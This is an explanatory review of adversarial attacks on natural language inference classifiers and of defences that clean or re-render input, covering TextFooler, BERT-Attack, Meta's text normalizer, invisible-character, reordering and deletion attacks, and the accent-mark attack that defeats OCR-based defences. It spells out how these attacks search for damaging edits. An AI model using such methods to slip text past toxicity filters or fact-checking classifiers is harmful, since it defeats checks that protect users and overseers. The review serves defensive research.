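# Input preprocessing and pipeline design as defences for natural language inference models

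## What NLI models do, how they are attacked and where a defence can sit

Natural language inference (NLI), or textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI model receives a premise, which it must take as true, and a hypothesis to judge against it, and returns one of three labels. If the premise is "Two nurses are eating lunch in the hospital garden", the correct label for the hypothesis "Two people are outdoors" is *entailment*, because it must be true if the premise is. The correct label for "The nurses are asleep" is *contradiction*. For "The nurses are old friends" it is *neutral*, because the premise neither implies this nor rules it out.

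A misspelling or a synonym in either text can change the label an NLI model assigns, even though a person would label the altered pair as before. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. One defence is to retrain the model on adversarial examples. Other defences leave the core of the classifier unchanged. A preprocessing defence changes the input text before it reaches the classifier, and a pipeline defence changes the sequence of steps or models that leads from input to label.

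### Data and uses

Two large datasets dominate the field. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a set of 570,152 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. Crowdworkers saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Because both sentences in a pair refer to the same photo, annotators can assume that they describe the same event. Without that assumption, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific would not contradict one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic.

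SNLI is rather easy because its captions are short and concrete. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced MNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. The training data and the "matched" test items come from five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test items come from the other five. In both datasets, all five annotators agreed on only about 58% of the pairs they checked, which matters when interpreting a defence that changes accuracy by a point or two.

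One current use of NLI is checking what language models write. In *HalluScan* (2026), the premise is the most relevant passage of evidence, the hypothesis is a single claim from the model's answer, and a low probability of entailment is a warning sign. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) scores each claim against successive windows of the source. Its classifier is a DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, the 2018 Google language model on which many later text classifiers are based. It has 435 million parameters, nearly twenty times fewer than the model that extracts the claims. Large language models can also judge entailment when prompted, as in *CLATTER* (2025), but small fine-tuned classifiers were still in use in 2026.

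### From characters to label

An input to an NLI model starts as a string of character codes. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into fragments. The classifier takes the tokens of the premise and hypothesis together and computes a score for each of the three labels. The label with the highest score is normally the output, though a larger system may apply a further rule.

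Each stage can fail in its own way. A reader hardly notices "outdoosr" in place of "outdoors", but the tokeniser no longer finds the word and passes the classifier a few fragments that mean little together. Invisible characters can do the same damage without changing how the text looks. Replacing "outdoors" with "outside" causes no such problem in the tokeniser, so if the label then changes, the fault lies in what the classifier has learned about the two words. The steps around the classifier can also fail. One detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented content, cuts its NLI input off at 512 tokens, so padding could push a decisive sentence past the limit. It then takes the highest contradiction score among an answer's sentences, so one misjudged sentence can decide the verdict on the whole answer.

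A defence can sit at any of these points. Before the tokeniser, it can normalise odd characters or correct spelling. It can also replace words or paraphrase whole sentences before they reach the classifier. Around the classifier, it can flag suspicious inputs, split a long premise into pieces or make a model write an explanation before it answers. The position limits what the defence can repair. For example, a spelling corrector cannot repair "outside", because the word is spelled correctly.

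### Four kinds of hard input

Attacks on text differ mostly in how much of the text they change. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) sorts them into character-level, word-level, sentence-level and mixed attacks. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, and a spell-checker can catch many of these changes. Word substitutions replace a word with a near-synonym and usually leave no misspelling to catch.

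Whole-sentence rewrites leave even less for a defence to detect, because they need not keep any of the original wording. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 to 40% of rewrites got past modern fact-checking pipelines, compared with at most 3.9% for changes to single words or characters, though those smaller changes had to be prepared on stand-in models.

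Test sets written to defeat shortcuts measure generalisation, which is whether a model has learned inference or only a pattern that works on its training data. They differ from attacks because no attacker alters an input while the system runs.

The stress tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) are a borderline case. Several of them edit existing MNLI items, but they apply the same recipe to every item and every model instead of searching for edits that fool a particular model. Three of the recipes rely on the fact that adding a statement that is always true doesn't change an item's label, whether that label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. The accuracies below are for the best single sentence-encoding model on MNLI at the time, tested on matched items. Guessing would give 33%.

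| Test | Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI items | None | 74.2% |
| Antonyms | Pair a sentence with a copy in which one word has become its opposite | 15.1% |
| Numbers | Change a quantity, or put "more than" or "less than" before it | 21.2% |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| Length | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 48.2% |
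| Spelling | Swap two letters or hit a neighbouring key in one word of the hypothesis | 51.1% |

The change in the spelling row is actually at the character level. The damage varied considerably between models, and three of the other five lost only about five points.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models treat overlap in wording as entailment, and they built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, to test for three such shortcuts. A model may assume that a premise entails any sentence made of its own words, and so conclude "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor". It may accept any unbroken run of words from the premise, and take "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced". Or it may accept any complete clause, even one that follows "if". HANS uses two labels, entailment and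 non-entailment, so guessing gives 50%. Where the shortcut led to the wrong answer, the four models that McCoy and colleagues had trained on MNLI mostly scored under 10%. Training on MNLI did little to correct the word-overlap shortcut, since 2,158 of its training pairs support it and only 261 contradict it. More varied training pairs help. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added 1,215 examples and raised BERT's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.73 on the overlap items where the shortcut fails.

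The examples in ANLI were written by people instead of generated from templates. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. Writers saw the model's scores after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones. Other people then checked that the intended label was correct. The first round used BERT. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models, a more heavily trained version of BERT, which were also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The dataset has about 163,000 training pairs, with 3,200 each for development and testing. A RoBERTa model trained on all the ANLI training data, together with SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds.

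Larger models did better, but by less than one might expect. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models. None scored above 70% on ANLI's third round, though the best reached 80 to 90% on some of the other sets. These were base models without instruction tuning, and much stronger models have appeared since. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MNLI items on which the largest Llama had been marked wrong, and found that all 40 were open to interpretation.

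HANS and ANLI examples contain nothing for preprocessing to clean. "The doctor near the actor danced", for instance, has no typo and no suspicious synonym. If a defence raises accuracy on such items, the system has become better at inference, but that is little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who swaps words until the label changes.

### How a word-substitution attack works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, one of the two usual attacks of this kind. The attacker cannot see inside the model but can submit texts and read the scores.

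The program begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn, submits what is left and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

importance of a word = score of the correct label with the word − score without it

If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the rise in the new label's score also counts towards the word's importance. The program then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the list and turns to the most important word that remains.

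For that word it looks up the 50 nearest synonyms in a table of word vectors and keeps those above a similarity threshold. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that, according to a separate similarity model, change the sentence's meaning too much. It then substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and runs the classifier. If any of them change the label, the program picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it uses the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if there are no words left to try.

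This attack cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%. The program needed about 60 queries per item and changed 18.5% of the words, or one or two words in an eight-word hypothesis. On matched MNLI items, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%. The attack depends heavily on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on SNLI fell only to 59.2%.

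*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this structure but changes how the attack ranks words and finds replacements. It ranks each word by replacing it with a blank marker, and takes candidate replacements from BERT, which proposes words likely to appear at that position in the sentence. These candidates fit the context better than entries from a synonym table, but they may not mean the same thing as the original word, and an antonym often fits just as well. Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms for sentiment tasks but not for NLI.

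They also attacked the premise and hypothesis separately. BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI items fell to 7.9% when they changed only the hypothesis and to 11.9% when they changed only the premise. A defence that cleans only one of the two texts would leave the model open to attacks through the other.

### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has altered. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test items that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has run. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct items that the attack turns into errors:

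attack success rate = (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

A model with 90% clean accuracy and 25% after-attack accuracy on 1,000 items gets 900 right before the attack and 250 after it. It loses 650 of its 900 correct answers, or about 72%.

Papers calculate the success rate with different denominators. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all test items, which would turn this 72% into 65%. The success rate can also make a bad defence look good. If a preprocessing step damages ordinary inputs so badly that clean accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, while after-attack accuracy stays at 25%, the success rate falls from 72% to 58%, even though the system is right no more often under attack than before. It is safer to look at clean and after-attack accuracy.

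How the tester applies the attack matters at least as much. In a fixed attack, the tester makes adversarial examples without reference to the defence, typically against the undefended model, and then passes them through the defence. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) contrasts this with generating new examples for every model tested, and criticises some papers for not saying which method they used. An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system and can adjust to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) advises including preprocessing functions in the attacked system wherever possible.

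A good result against a fixed attack is an optimistic estimate of how a defence would hold up in use. Suppose a fixed attack has changed "child" to "youngster", and the defence has a table that turns "youngster" back into "child". The defence looks perfect against that attack. But an attacker who queries the defended system will see that "youngster" has no effect and try other words until they find one missing from the table. Plain TextFooler will do this as soon as its queries run through the defence, and an attacker who has read the table can do it faster.

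### Why sentence pairs are hard to clean

A sentiment classifier reads one text, and most words in that text don't affect the label. "A man I know loved this film" is positive, and it stays positive if "man" is changed to "person". In NLI the label depends on how two texts relate, so the same kind of edit to one of them can change the correct label.

The premise "A man is waiting for a bus" entails the hypothesis "A man is waiting". Replacing "man" with "person" in the hypothesis preserves the entailment, because every man is a person. Making the same replacement only in the premise changes the label to neutral, because the person might be a woman. Jin and colleagues report a similar error by TextFooler, which replaced "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis and changed the correct label from entailment to neutral.

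Human checks suggest that this happens fairly often. People gave the original and the attacked text the same label 92% of the time for TextFooler's film reviews, but only 85% of the time for SNLI. With BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on film reviews and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. The samples were small, about a hundred items each, but the drop on MNLI is large. Some of the "errors" behind an after-attack accuracy of 7.9% must be reasonable answers to the altered text, so it is unrealistic to expect a defence to recover all of those items.

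The similarity check meant to prevent this is weak on short sentences. When Jin and colleagues switched it off, the average similarity between original and attacked text fell from 0.65 to 0.58 on film reviews, but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI.

A defence that edits text can change the correct label, just as an attack can. Making every replacement in both texts at once prevents this for the man at the bus stop, but not in every case. The premise "A man is waiting" and the hypothesis "A woman is waiting" contradict each other if they describe the same scene. If the defence replaces both nouns with "person", the sentences become identical and the classifier will report entailment, which is correct for the edited pair but wrong for the original. The same replacement would not change the sentiment of a film review.

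## Undoing character tricks with rules: Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer

The safest edit a defence can make is to restore what the writer originally typed. If an attacker has put invisible characters between the letters of "outdoors", deleting them restores the word exactly and leaves the relation between premise and hypothesis unchanged. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) applies this idea in the Adversarial Text Normalizer, a set of string rules that runs before the tokeniser. It contains no trained model, so the same rules can work with any classifier. Bitton et al. designed it for social media, where people disguise hateful posts to get them past a filter, and where an NLI model can check a claim against reputable sources.

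### The rules

The rule for inserted punctuation splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks in each word, ignoring those at the beginning or end because they don't break the word up. If the count is below a threshold, or the word looks like a web address, the rule leaves the word unchanged. Otherwise it replaces the marks with spaces, removes surplus spaces and joins neighbouring single characters.

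One of the paper's examples is "This is augmented text" with punctuation scattered through it:

Th.i.s ,is …a.ug;m!en't?ed,te!x.t

Splitting at the spaces gives four pieces. The program removes the two full stops inside "Th.i.s", the five marks inside the third piece and the two inside the last. It leaves ",is" unchanged because its only mark is a comma at the front. The result is "This ,is …augmented,text", with every word whole again but stray marks still at the edges.

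The steps that Bitton and colleagues describe don't quite produce this result. Replacing the full stops in "Th.i.s" with spaces gives "Th i s", and joining only the single characters would give "Th is", so the actual program must join longer fragments too. The example also suggests that two marks inside a word are enough to trigger the rule. That could be a problem for NLI, where a label often depends on a number, because "1,2,3" might become "123".

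Other insertions are simpler to undo. Where spaces separate the letters of a word, as in "t e x t", joining neighbouring single letters is enough. Zero-width characters, which take up no room on screen, can be deleted.

The program replaces look-alike characters using tables that pair each one with a character on an ordinary keyboard. The tables cover letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a", and the "fonts" that people paste into posts, which are separate Unicode characters that look like bold or handwritten letters.

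The last rule restores censored words. Bitton and colleagues listed toxic words that users often disguise and wrote a search pattern for each. Each pattern requires the first and last letters and allows punctuation in place of any letter between them, so "k!ll" becomes "kill". It would miss "k***", another of their examples of censorship, because the last letter is gone. The NLI test did not include this kind of disguise.

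### Five NLI models on altered ANLI items

The test used DeBERTa, RoBERTa, T5, BERT and ALBERT, in versions with 17 to 220 million parameters. All five had been trained on SNLI, MNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI, so their training data included many examples written to fool a model. The test items came from the three ANLI test sets.

Bitton and colleagues altered the items with AugLy, an open-source Meta library that imitates what real users do to content on social media (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022). They randomized the settings for each text. For example, the share of words to alter could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. They do not specify whether they altered the premise, the hypothesis or both.

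The table gives accuracy in per cent on round 1, without the rules and then with them.

| Alteration | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | T5 | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 → 65.0 | 62.1 → 61.8 | 58.9 → 58.9 | 53.8 → 54.0 | 63.0 → 62.9 |
| Zero-width characters | 36.2 → 65.3 | 35.5 → 61.8 | 34.3 → 58.7 | 53.8 → 54.0 | 31.9 → 62.8 |
| Styled fonts | 39.1 → 64.0 | 40.0 → 60.5 | 50.1 → 58.5 | 36.4 → 51.8 | 62.3 → 63.1 |
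| Unicode look-alikes | 44.9 → 63.6 | 44.3 → 61.0 | 42.1 → 58.0 | 38.2 → 52.4 | 53.4 → 62.0 |
| Punctuation | 34.6 → 46.4 | 32.4 → 40.4 | 32.7 → 38.8 | 32.6 → 41.2 | 34.4 → 39.9 |
| Spaces | 33.2 → 35.1 | 36.4 → 38.0 | 38.5 → 39.8 | 40.2 → 39.5 | 33.6 → 34.6 |
| Keyboard symbols ("tex7") | 44.7 → 44.6 | 45.3 → 43.8 | 44.2 → 43.8 | 39.6 → 40.5 | 44.0 → 43.8 |
| Typos | 48.1 → 47.7 | 46.7 → 46.8 | 44.2 → 44.2 | 42.9 → 42.9 | 45.0 → 44.9 |
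| Split words | 46.6 → 47.1 | 45.5 → 45.8 | 42.9 → 42.8 | 41.4 → 41.6 | 44.3 → 43.7 |
| Merged words | 59.9 → 59.7 | 60.1 → 60.0 | 57.2 → 57.3 | 48.0 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 58.5 |

Zero-width characters cut DeBERTa's accuracy from 65.0% to 36.2%, not far above chance, and the rules brought it back to 65.3%. Bitton and colleagues report this as their largest gain, at "29.1%". That figure is in percentage points; the relative increase is 80%. ALBERT gained more in their own results, rising 30.9 points from 31.9% to 62.8%.

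Zero-width characters did not affect BERT's performance, probably because its standard tokeniser deletes them. Styled fonts hardly affected ALBERT, probably because its tokeniser converts most of them to plain letters. How much the normaliser helps therefore depends on how much cleaning the tokeniser already does.

The rules did much less against inserted punctuation and spaces. On average across the five models, punctuation lowered scores by 27 points, of which the rules recovered 8. Spaces lowered them by 24 points, of which the rules recovered only 1. Bitton and colleagues saw a similar weakness on hate speech and suggest that the program fails to remove some of the whitespace that AugLy inserts. A more basic difficulty is that once there are spaces between all the letters, it is hard to tell a gap inside a word from a gap between two words.

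The largest gains in rounds 2 and 3 were smaller, at 13.2 and 12.6 points, mainly because the models scored only about 45% on the unaltered items and so had less accuracy to lose. Against zero-width characters, the rules again restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

The rules don't fix typos, split words, merged words or keyboard symbols. "Th!s is @ugmented tex7" comes out unchanged, although Bitton and colleagues list this kind of swap among the replacements their program handles. This gap matters because keyboard symbols lower DeBERTa's score by 20 points and typos lower it by 17. Fixing a typo requires some knowledge of which words exist, which a spelling corrector has. Bitton and colleagues kept to string manipulation because they thought anything more would take too much computation.

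The rules did little harm to accuracy on unaltered text. The largest drop was 0.6 points, or seven items out of 1,200, for ALBERT on round 3. On alterations the rules do not cover, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.0 points.

All of these attacks are fixed, and AugLy also places its characters at random, whereas an optimised invisible-character attack searches for the positions that do the most damage. The position of a zero-width character hardly matters, because the normaliser can delete it anywhere in the text, provided its rules cover that character.

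### When attackers can read the code

An adaptive attacker would look for tricks that the rules miss. Bitton and colleagues tested this on hate speech, not on NLI. They asked a cybersecurity red team, whose job is to find weaknesses in systems by attacking them, to disguise hateful text. In the first half of the session, the participants used tricks they had seen online. In the second half, they could read the normaliser's code and tried to get around it. On the 98 samples they produced, the average score of five hate-speech models rose only from 39.52% to 41.32% with the rules on.

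These scores are probably not accuracies, because the lowest, 32.41%, does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 98. They all fit an F1 score averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, if all 98 samples were hateful. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) reports F1 for hate-speech models on Dynabench, the platform that Bitton and colleagues used. With only one class in the test set, this average cannot exceed 50%. On this reading, the models caught about 66% of the samples without the rules and 71% with them.

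So the models did better than "40%" suggests, but the rules helped with only about one sample in twenty. Many of the samples used typos or keyboard symbols, which the rules do not cover. Others stretched words ("hellllooooo") or replaced them with emojis. The results pool both halves of the session, so they don't measure how much reading the code helped. Bitton and colleagues conclude that the normaliser protects well enough even against adaptive attackers, which seems too strong a claim for a gain of five points.

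### Speed and upkeep

The program processes about 77 examples a second on one server processor, or 13 milliseconds each. Ma and colleagues measured the same five types of NLI model at 7 to 10 examples a second without a graphics card. The rules would therefore add roughly a tenth to the running time, though the machines may have differed.

The main advantage of rules over retraining is that a developer can respond to a new trick more quickly. Retraining requires collecting or generating examples of the trick, then training and redeploying the model, whereas adding a rule means writing and testing one more function. The disadvantage is that someone has to notice the trick first, and the tables and word lists keep growing.

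Bitton and colleagues recommend rules for character tricks and retraining for attacks that change the wording. Their results support using rules for character tricks, because training on three rounds of ANLI had not protected the models from zero-width characters. However, they did not retrain any model on AugLy's alterations, so they did not compare the rules with retraining on the same tricks.

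### Unicode clean-up since 2025

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine similar clean-up steps or the damage they are meant to undo, though none tested the steps as a defence for NLI. Large models can sometimes understand the altered text without clean-up, which is one reason to doubt that the rules are still needed. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters called variation selectors after every character of school maths problems. With one selector after each character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, but with three it fell to 70.6%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one and to 2.2% with three.

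Variation selectors are another example of the upkeep problem. Unicode classes them as marks, so a rule that deletes only format characters, such as zero-width spaces, leaves the selectors in.

Some tokenisers do part of the clean-up themselves by applying NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that converts styled and full-width letters to plain ones. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. On styled Unicode text, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average, but the one whose tokeniser applies NFKC lost only 11%. Increasing model size helped little, as models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters were about equally fragile across the whole benchmark, which also includes typos and other noise.

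*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent test of such rules, on detecting AI-written text. It pairs a DeBERTa-v3 classifier with a clean-up step that swaps look-alikes, strips accents and deletes format characters. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, a version trained on raw data, which included attacked texts, caught 85.78% of AI texts with look-alike letters and 73.80% of those with zero-width spaces. Cleaning the input at test time raised both figures to 96.98%, the same as on unaltered text. It made almost no difference to detection under the other ten kinds of attack or on ordinary text.

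Cleaning the training data as well was a mistake because it made many attacked texts identical to their originals. Deduplication then deleted them, so the model was no longer trained on those attacks. When Mady and colleagues gave such a model uncleaned input, it detected only 11.05% of the look-alike texts and 1.12% of the zero-width ones. This fits the earlier advice to combine rules with retraining, provided the rules are not applied to the training data.

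No standard procedure removes every character trick. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied hidden watermarks made from the same characters and listed what each Unicode step erases. NFKC leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. Catching it requires Unicode's separate, hand-compiled list of look-alikes, which is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. Deleting every invisible character is also unsafe in some languages, since two of these characters change how letters join in Arabic and many Indic scripts.

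Even in English, NFKC can change what a text means. It turns "10²" into "102" and "2½" into "21⁄2". A premise about 10² cells would then contradict a hypothesis about a hundred cells. The text-cleaning pipeline in *Institutional Books* (2026) uses NFKC only for temporary internal comparisons, and the text it stores gets a milder clean-up that includes deleting zero-width spaces. An NLI classifier has to read the cleaned text itself, so a safer rule might convert styled letters but leave superscripts and fractions alone.

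## Rendering text as an image and reading it back

A table of look-alikes protects only against the characters it lists. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) proposed a defence that needs no table. A program renders the incoming text as an image, reads it back as text with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the result to the unchanged classifier. Inputs that look the same on screen should then reach the classifier as the same string, whatever characters the attacker used.

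### Stored text and displayed text

A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes, and a rendering program turns the codes into shapes. Many different sequences produce the same shapes. People see the shapes but a classifier receives the codes, so an attacker can change its input without changing what people see.

Bad Characters covers four ways to alter the encoded text with little or no visible change: invisible characters, look-alikes, reordering and deletion. Meta's rules also target the first two. Reordering and deletion use control codes.

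Reordering relies on codes that let Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left, share a line with English. One of these codes forces the text after it to display backwards. If an attacker stores this code followed by "4321", the reader sees "1234". In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) describes a request to send money to account 1234, which a translation system rendered into French with account number 4321. A better tokeniser would not prevent this, because the digits are stored in the wrong order.

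In a deletion attack, the attacker stores an extra letter followed by a backspace code, so the letter disappears from the display but still reaches the classifier. This is harder in practice because copying and pasting usually drops the deleted characters, so the attacker has to submit the raw codes. Invisible characters and look-alikes are easier to deliver. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both survived delivery as real text messages to Android phones and iPhones.

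### The attack on an entailment model

The attack chooses its changes by differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's output. It starts with 32 random candidates, each a list of changes and positions. It makes a new candidate by shifting some of an existing one's values by a multiple of the difference between two others. The new candidate replaces an old one if it does at least as much damage, and the process runs for up to ten rounds. Less searching is often enough, since the first or second random attempt usually worked when Boucher made examples by hand, particularly against classifiers.

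For entailment, Boucher and colleagues attacked a RoBERTa model that Facebook had fine-tuned on MNLI. They allowed up to five changes per item, each an invisible character, a look-alike character, a swap in character order or a letter followed by a backspace. In the untargeted test, which used 500 items and counted any wrong label as a success, a single change lowered accuracy sharply. Each example took 51 seconds to make. One has the premise "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and the hypothesis "I am beyond proud." Adding five zero-width spaces to the premise cut the model's probability of contradiction from 99.8% to 0.3%.

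In the targeted test, the attacker tried to obtain each of the three labels for 100 items. One of the three labels is correct, so about 33% of attempts should succeed with no changes. With five changes, up to 80.0% succeeded. If nearly all the attempts at the correct label succeeded, the success rate for the two wrong labels was about 70%.

The attack still succeeded 79.6% of the time when the attacker saw only the model's chosen label, not its scores. Hiding the scores would obstruct TextFooler but does little against this attack.

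With ten changes, the attack was about as effective as five earlier attacks that leave visible misspellings or substituted words. An attacker who needs more than ten can add them, because the text looks the same with fifty invisible characters as with one. But not every trick works on every model. Invisible characters had no effect on BERT in Meta's NLI test or on the BERT model that Boucher and colleagues tested on finding names.

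The attack is now easy to run because TextAttack, a public toolkit for testing language models, includes it. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied it to the evidence in fact-checking systems, which serves as the premise. The search often selected names and main verbs, the words that connect the evidence to the claim. The changes affected both the retrieval of the evidence and the verdict.

### How well the OCR defence works

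Boucher and colleagues tested the defence on English-to-French translation, not on entailment. Their program first applied control codes to the text with ordinary string operations. It then drew the text as an image in Unifont, a font that covers most of Unicode, and read the image with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program they had fine-tuned on Unifont.

They passed 500 adversarial examples of each type through this pipeline. It stopped every attack based on invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those based on look-alikes. On unaltered text, it lowered the BLEU score by 6.2% because Tesseract sometimes misread ordinary text. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

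OCR errors could affect NLI quite differently from translation. A translation with one misread word is still mostly right, but a misread digit or a lost "not" can reverse an NLI label. Rendering text as an image also discards distinctions between character codes. In many fonts a capital "I" looks like a small "l", and "rn" looks like "m", so OCR may turn "modern" into "modem". Long premises are also difficult because an OCR model accepts an image of fixed size. The program has to cut the text into pieces, and a cut in the middle of a word leaves the model less context for reading it.

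The perfect scores need qualification too. The step that carries out control codes probably stopped the deletions, since it can remove the extra letters before the program draws anything. The test also used a fixed attack on the undefended translation model, so the search could not look for characters that Tesseract misreads. Such characters existed, because Tesseract made more mistakes on look-alikes than on ordinary letters.

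### Accent marks defeat the OCR step

Two years later, some of the same researchers ran the search against complete systems that included OCR. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) no longer required the changes to be strictly invisible, and added accents instead. Unicode has 256 combining marks, codes that put an accent on the preceding letter, even if that letter never normally carries one. The OCR model this time was TrOCR, a neural network from Microsoft.

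The table shows results with up to five marks per text. The translation scores are chrF, which compares short runs of characters in the model's translation with those in a human translation. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier behind OCR | Accuracy (%) | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| English–French translation behind OCR | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
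| German–English translation that reads images directly | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering from single characters, without images | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

Two marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier below the 50% that guessing would achieve. With five marks, the OCR model's output was on average 12 single-character edits away from the marked text. Dropping the marks would account for only five of those edits, so the model must also have misread letters.

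People did much better. Of 200 crowdworkers, 194 passed the quality check, and between 93.3% and 97.9% of them could retype a marked sentence correctly. They also judged whether 12 marked sentences were toxic. At least 93% answered correctly on every sentence except "this band sucks anyways", where 80.4% did, perhaps because people disagree about what counts as toxic. The sentences were short and hand-picked. The accents are easy to see, so a human moderator might well become suspicious, an advantage an automatic system would not have.

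*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) showed that small changes to images of text can fool OCR. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) describes attacks on newer, generative OCR models in which the attacker sees only the text they return. In both papers, the attacker can alter the image itself. In the OCR defence, the defender draws the image, so the attacker can change it only through the choice of characters, but can still add marks to it by using accents.

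None of these systems did NLI, but there is little reason to expect an NLI model to do better. OCR errors occur before the text reaches the classifier, which cannot recover a word garbled beyond recognition.

### What removing accents costs

*When Vision Fails* proposes deleting combining marks before rendering the text, using a one-line pattern that matches code points U+0300 to U+036F. This blocks the attack as tested, because all the marks in the experiments fall within that range.

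However, the pattern's range contains only 112 codes, so an attacker could try the other 144 marks. The pattern also misses Unicode's single codes for common accented letters such as "é". To catch them, the program must first split each one into a letter and a separate accent, which is a standard Unicode operation.

Splitting off diacritics and deleting them does little harm in English, beyond merging pairs such as "résumé" and "resume". In other languages it can erase the difference between two words. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, give the example of Greek, where νόμος means "law" and νομός means "county". For NLI, this causes the same problem as replacing both "man" and "woman" with "person", because the Greek for "The law changed" and "The county changed" would become identical.

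Vietnamese uses many accents, so losing them would badly damage the text, and restoring them afterwards is unreliable. Gorman and Pinter cite a system that got more than 40% of Vietnamese words wrong.

Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi marks lie outside the pattern's range, but they are at risk from a broader rule in the widely used Hugging Face tokeniser library, which deletes every mark that takes up no space of its own. In Hindi, this changes some consonants into others. Hebrew and Arabic writers usually omit the marks anyway, though the resulting ambiguity makes Hebrew harder for software to analyse. However, one medical language model defined Romanian terms better without their accents, probably because people often leave accents out when typing.

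Gorman and Pinter recommend encoding accents consistently and keeping them. That is sensible for ordinary text, but it would not stop the attack. A filter could keep only the accents that a language uses, but an attacker could still put those on the wrong letters. Where accents have to stay, *When Vision Fails* suggests training the OCR model on attacked text, but the defence would then require retraining.

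### Repairing the string instead

Boucher and colleagues also describe a separate repair for each type of change. These repairs operate on the stored text and need no OCR.

Deleting invisible characters is the simplest of these defences. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) identified only 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could use. But deletion can again cause problems for languages that need some of these characters. Gorman and Pinter trace the multilingual model mT5's poor vocabulary coverage in Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala to the absence of such characters, presumably because someone had removed them from the training data.

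For deletions, the program removes each backspace and the letter before it. Reordering needs more care, because deleting the control code from the account-number example would leave "4321", which is what the attacker wanted the model to read. The program instead has to apply Unicode's display rules and store the digits in the order they appear on screen.

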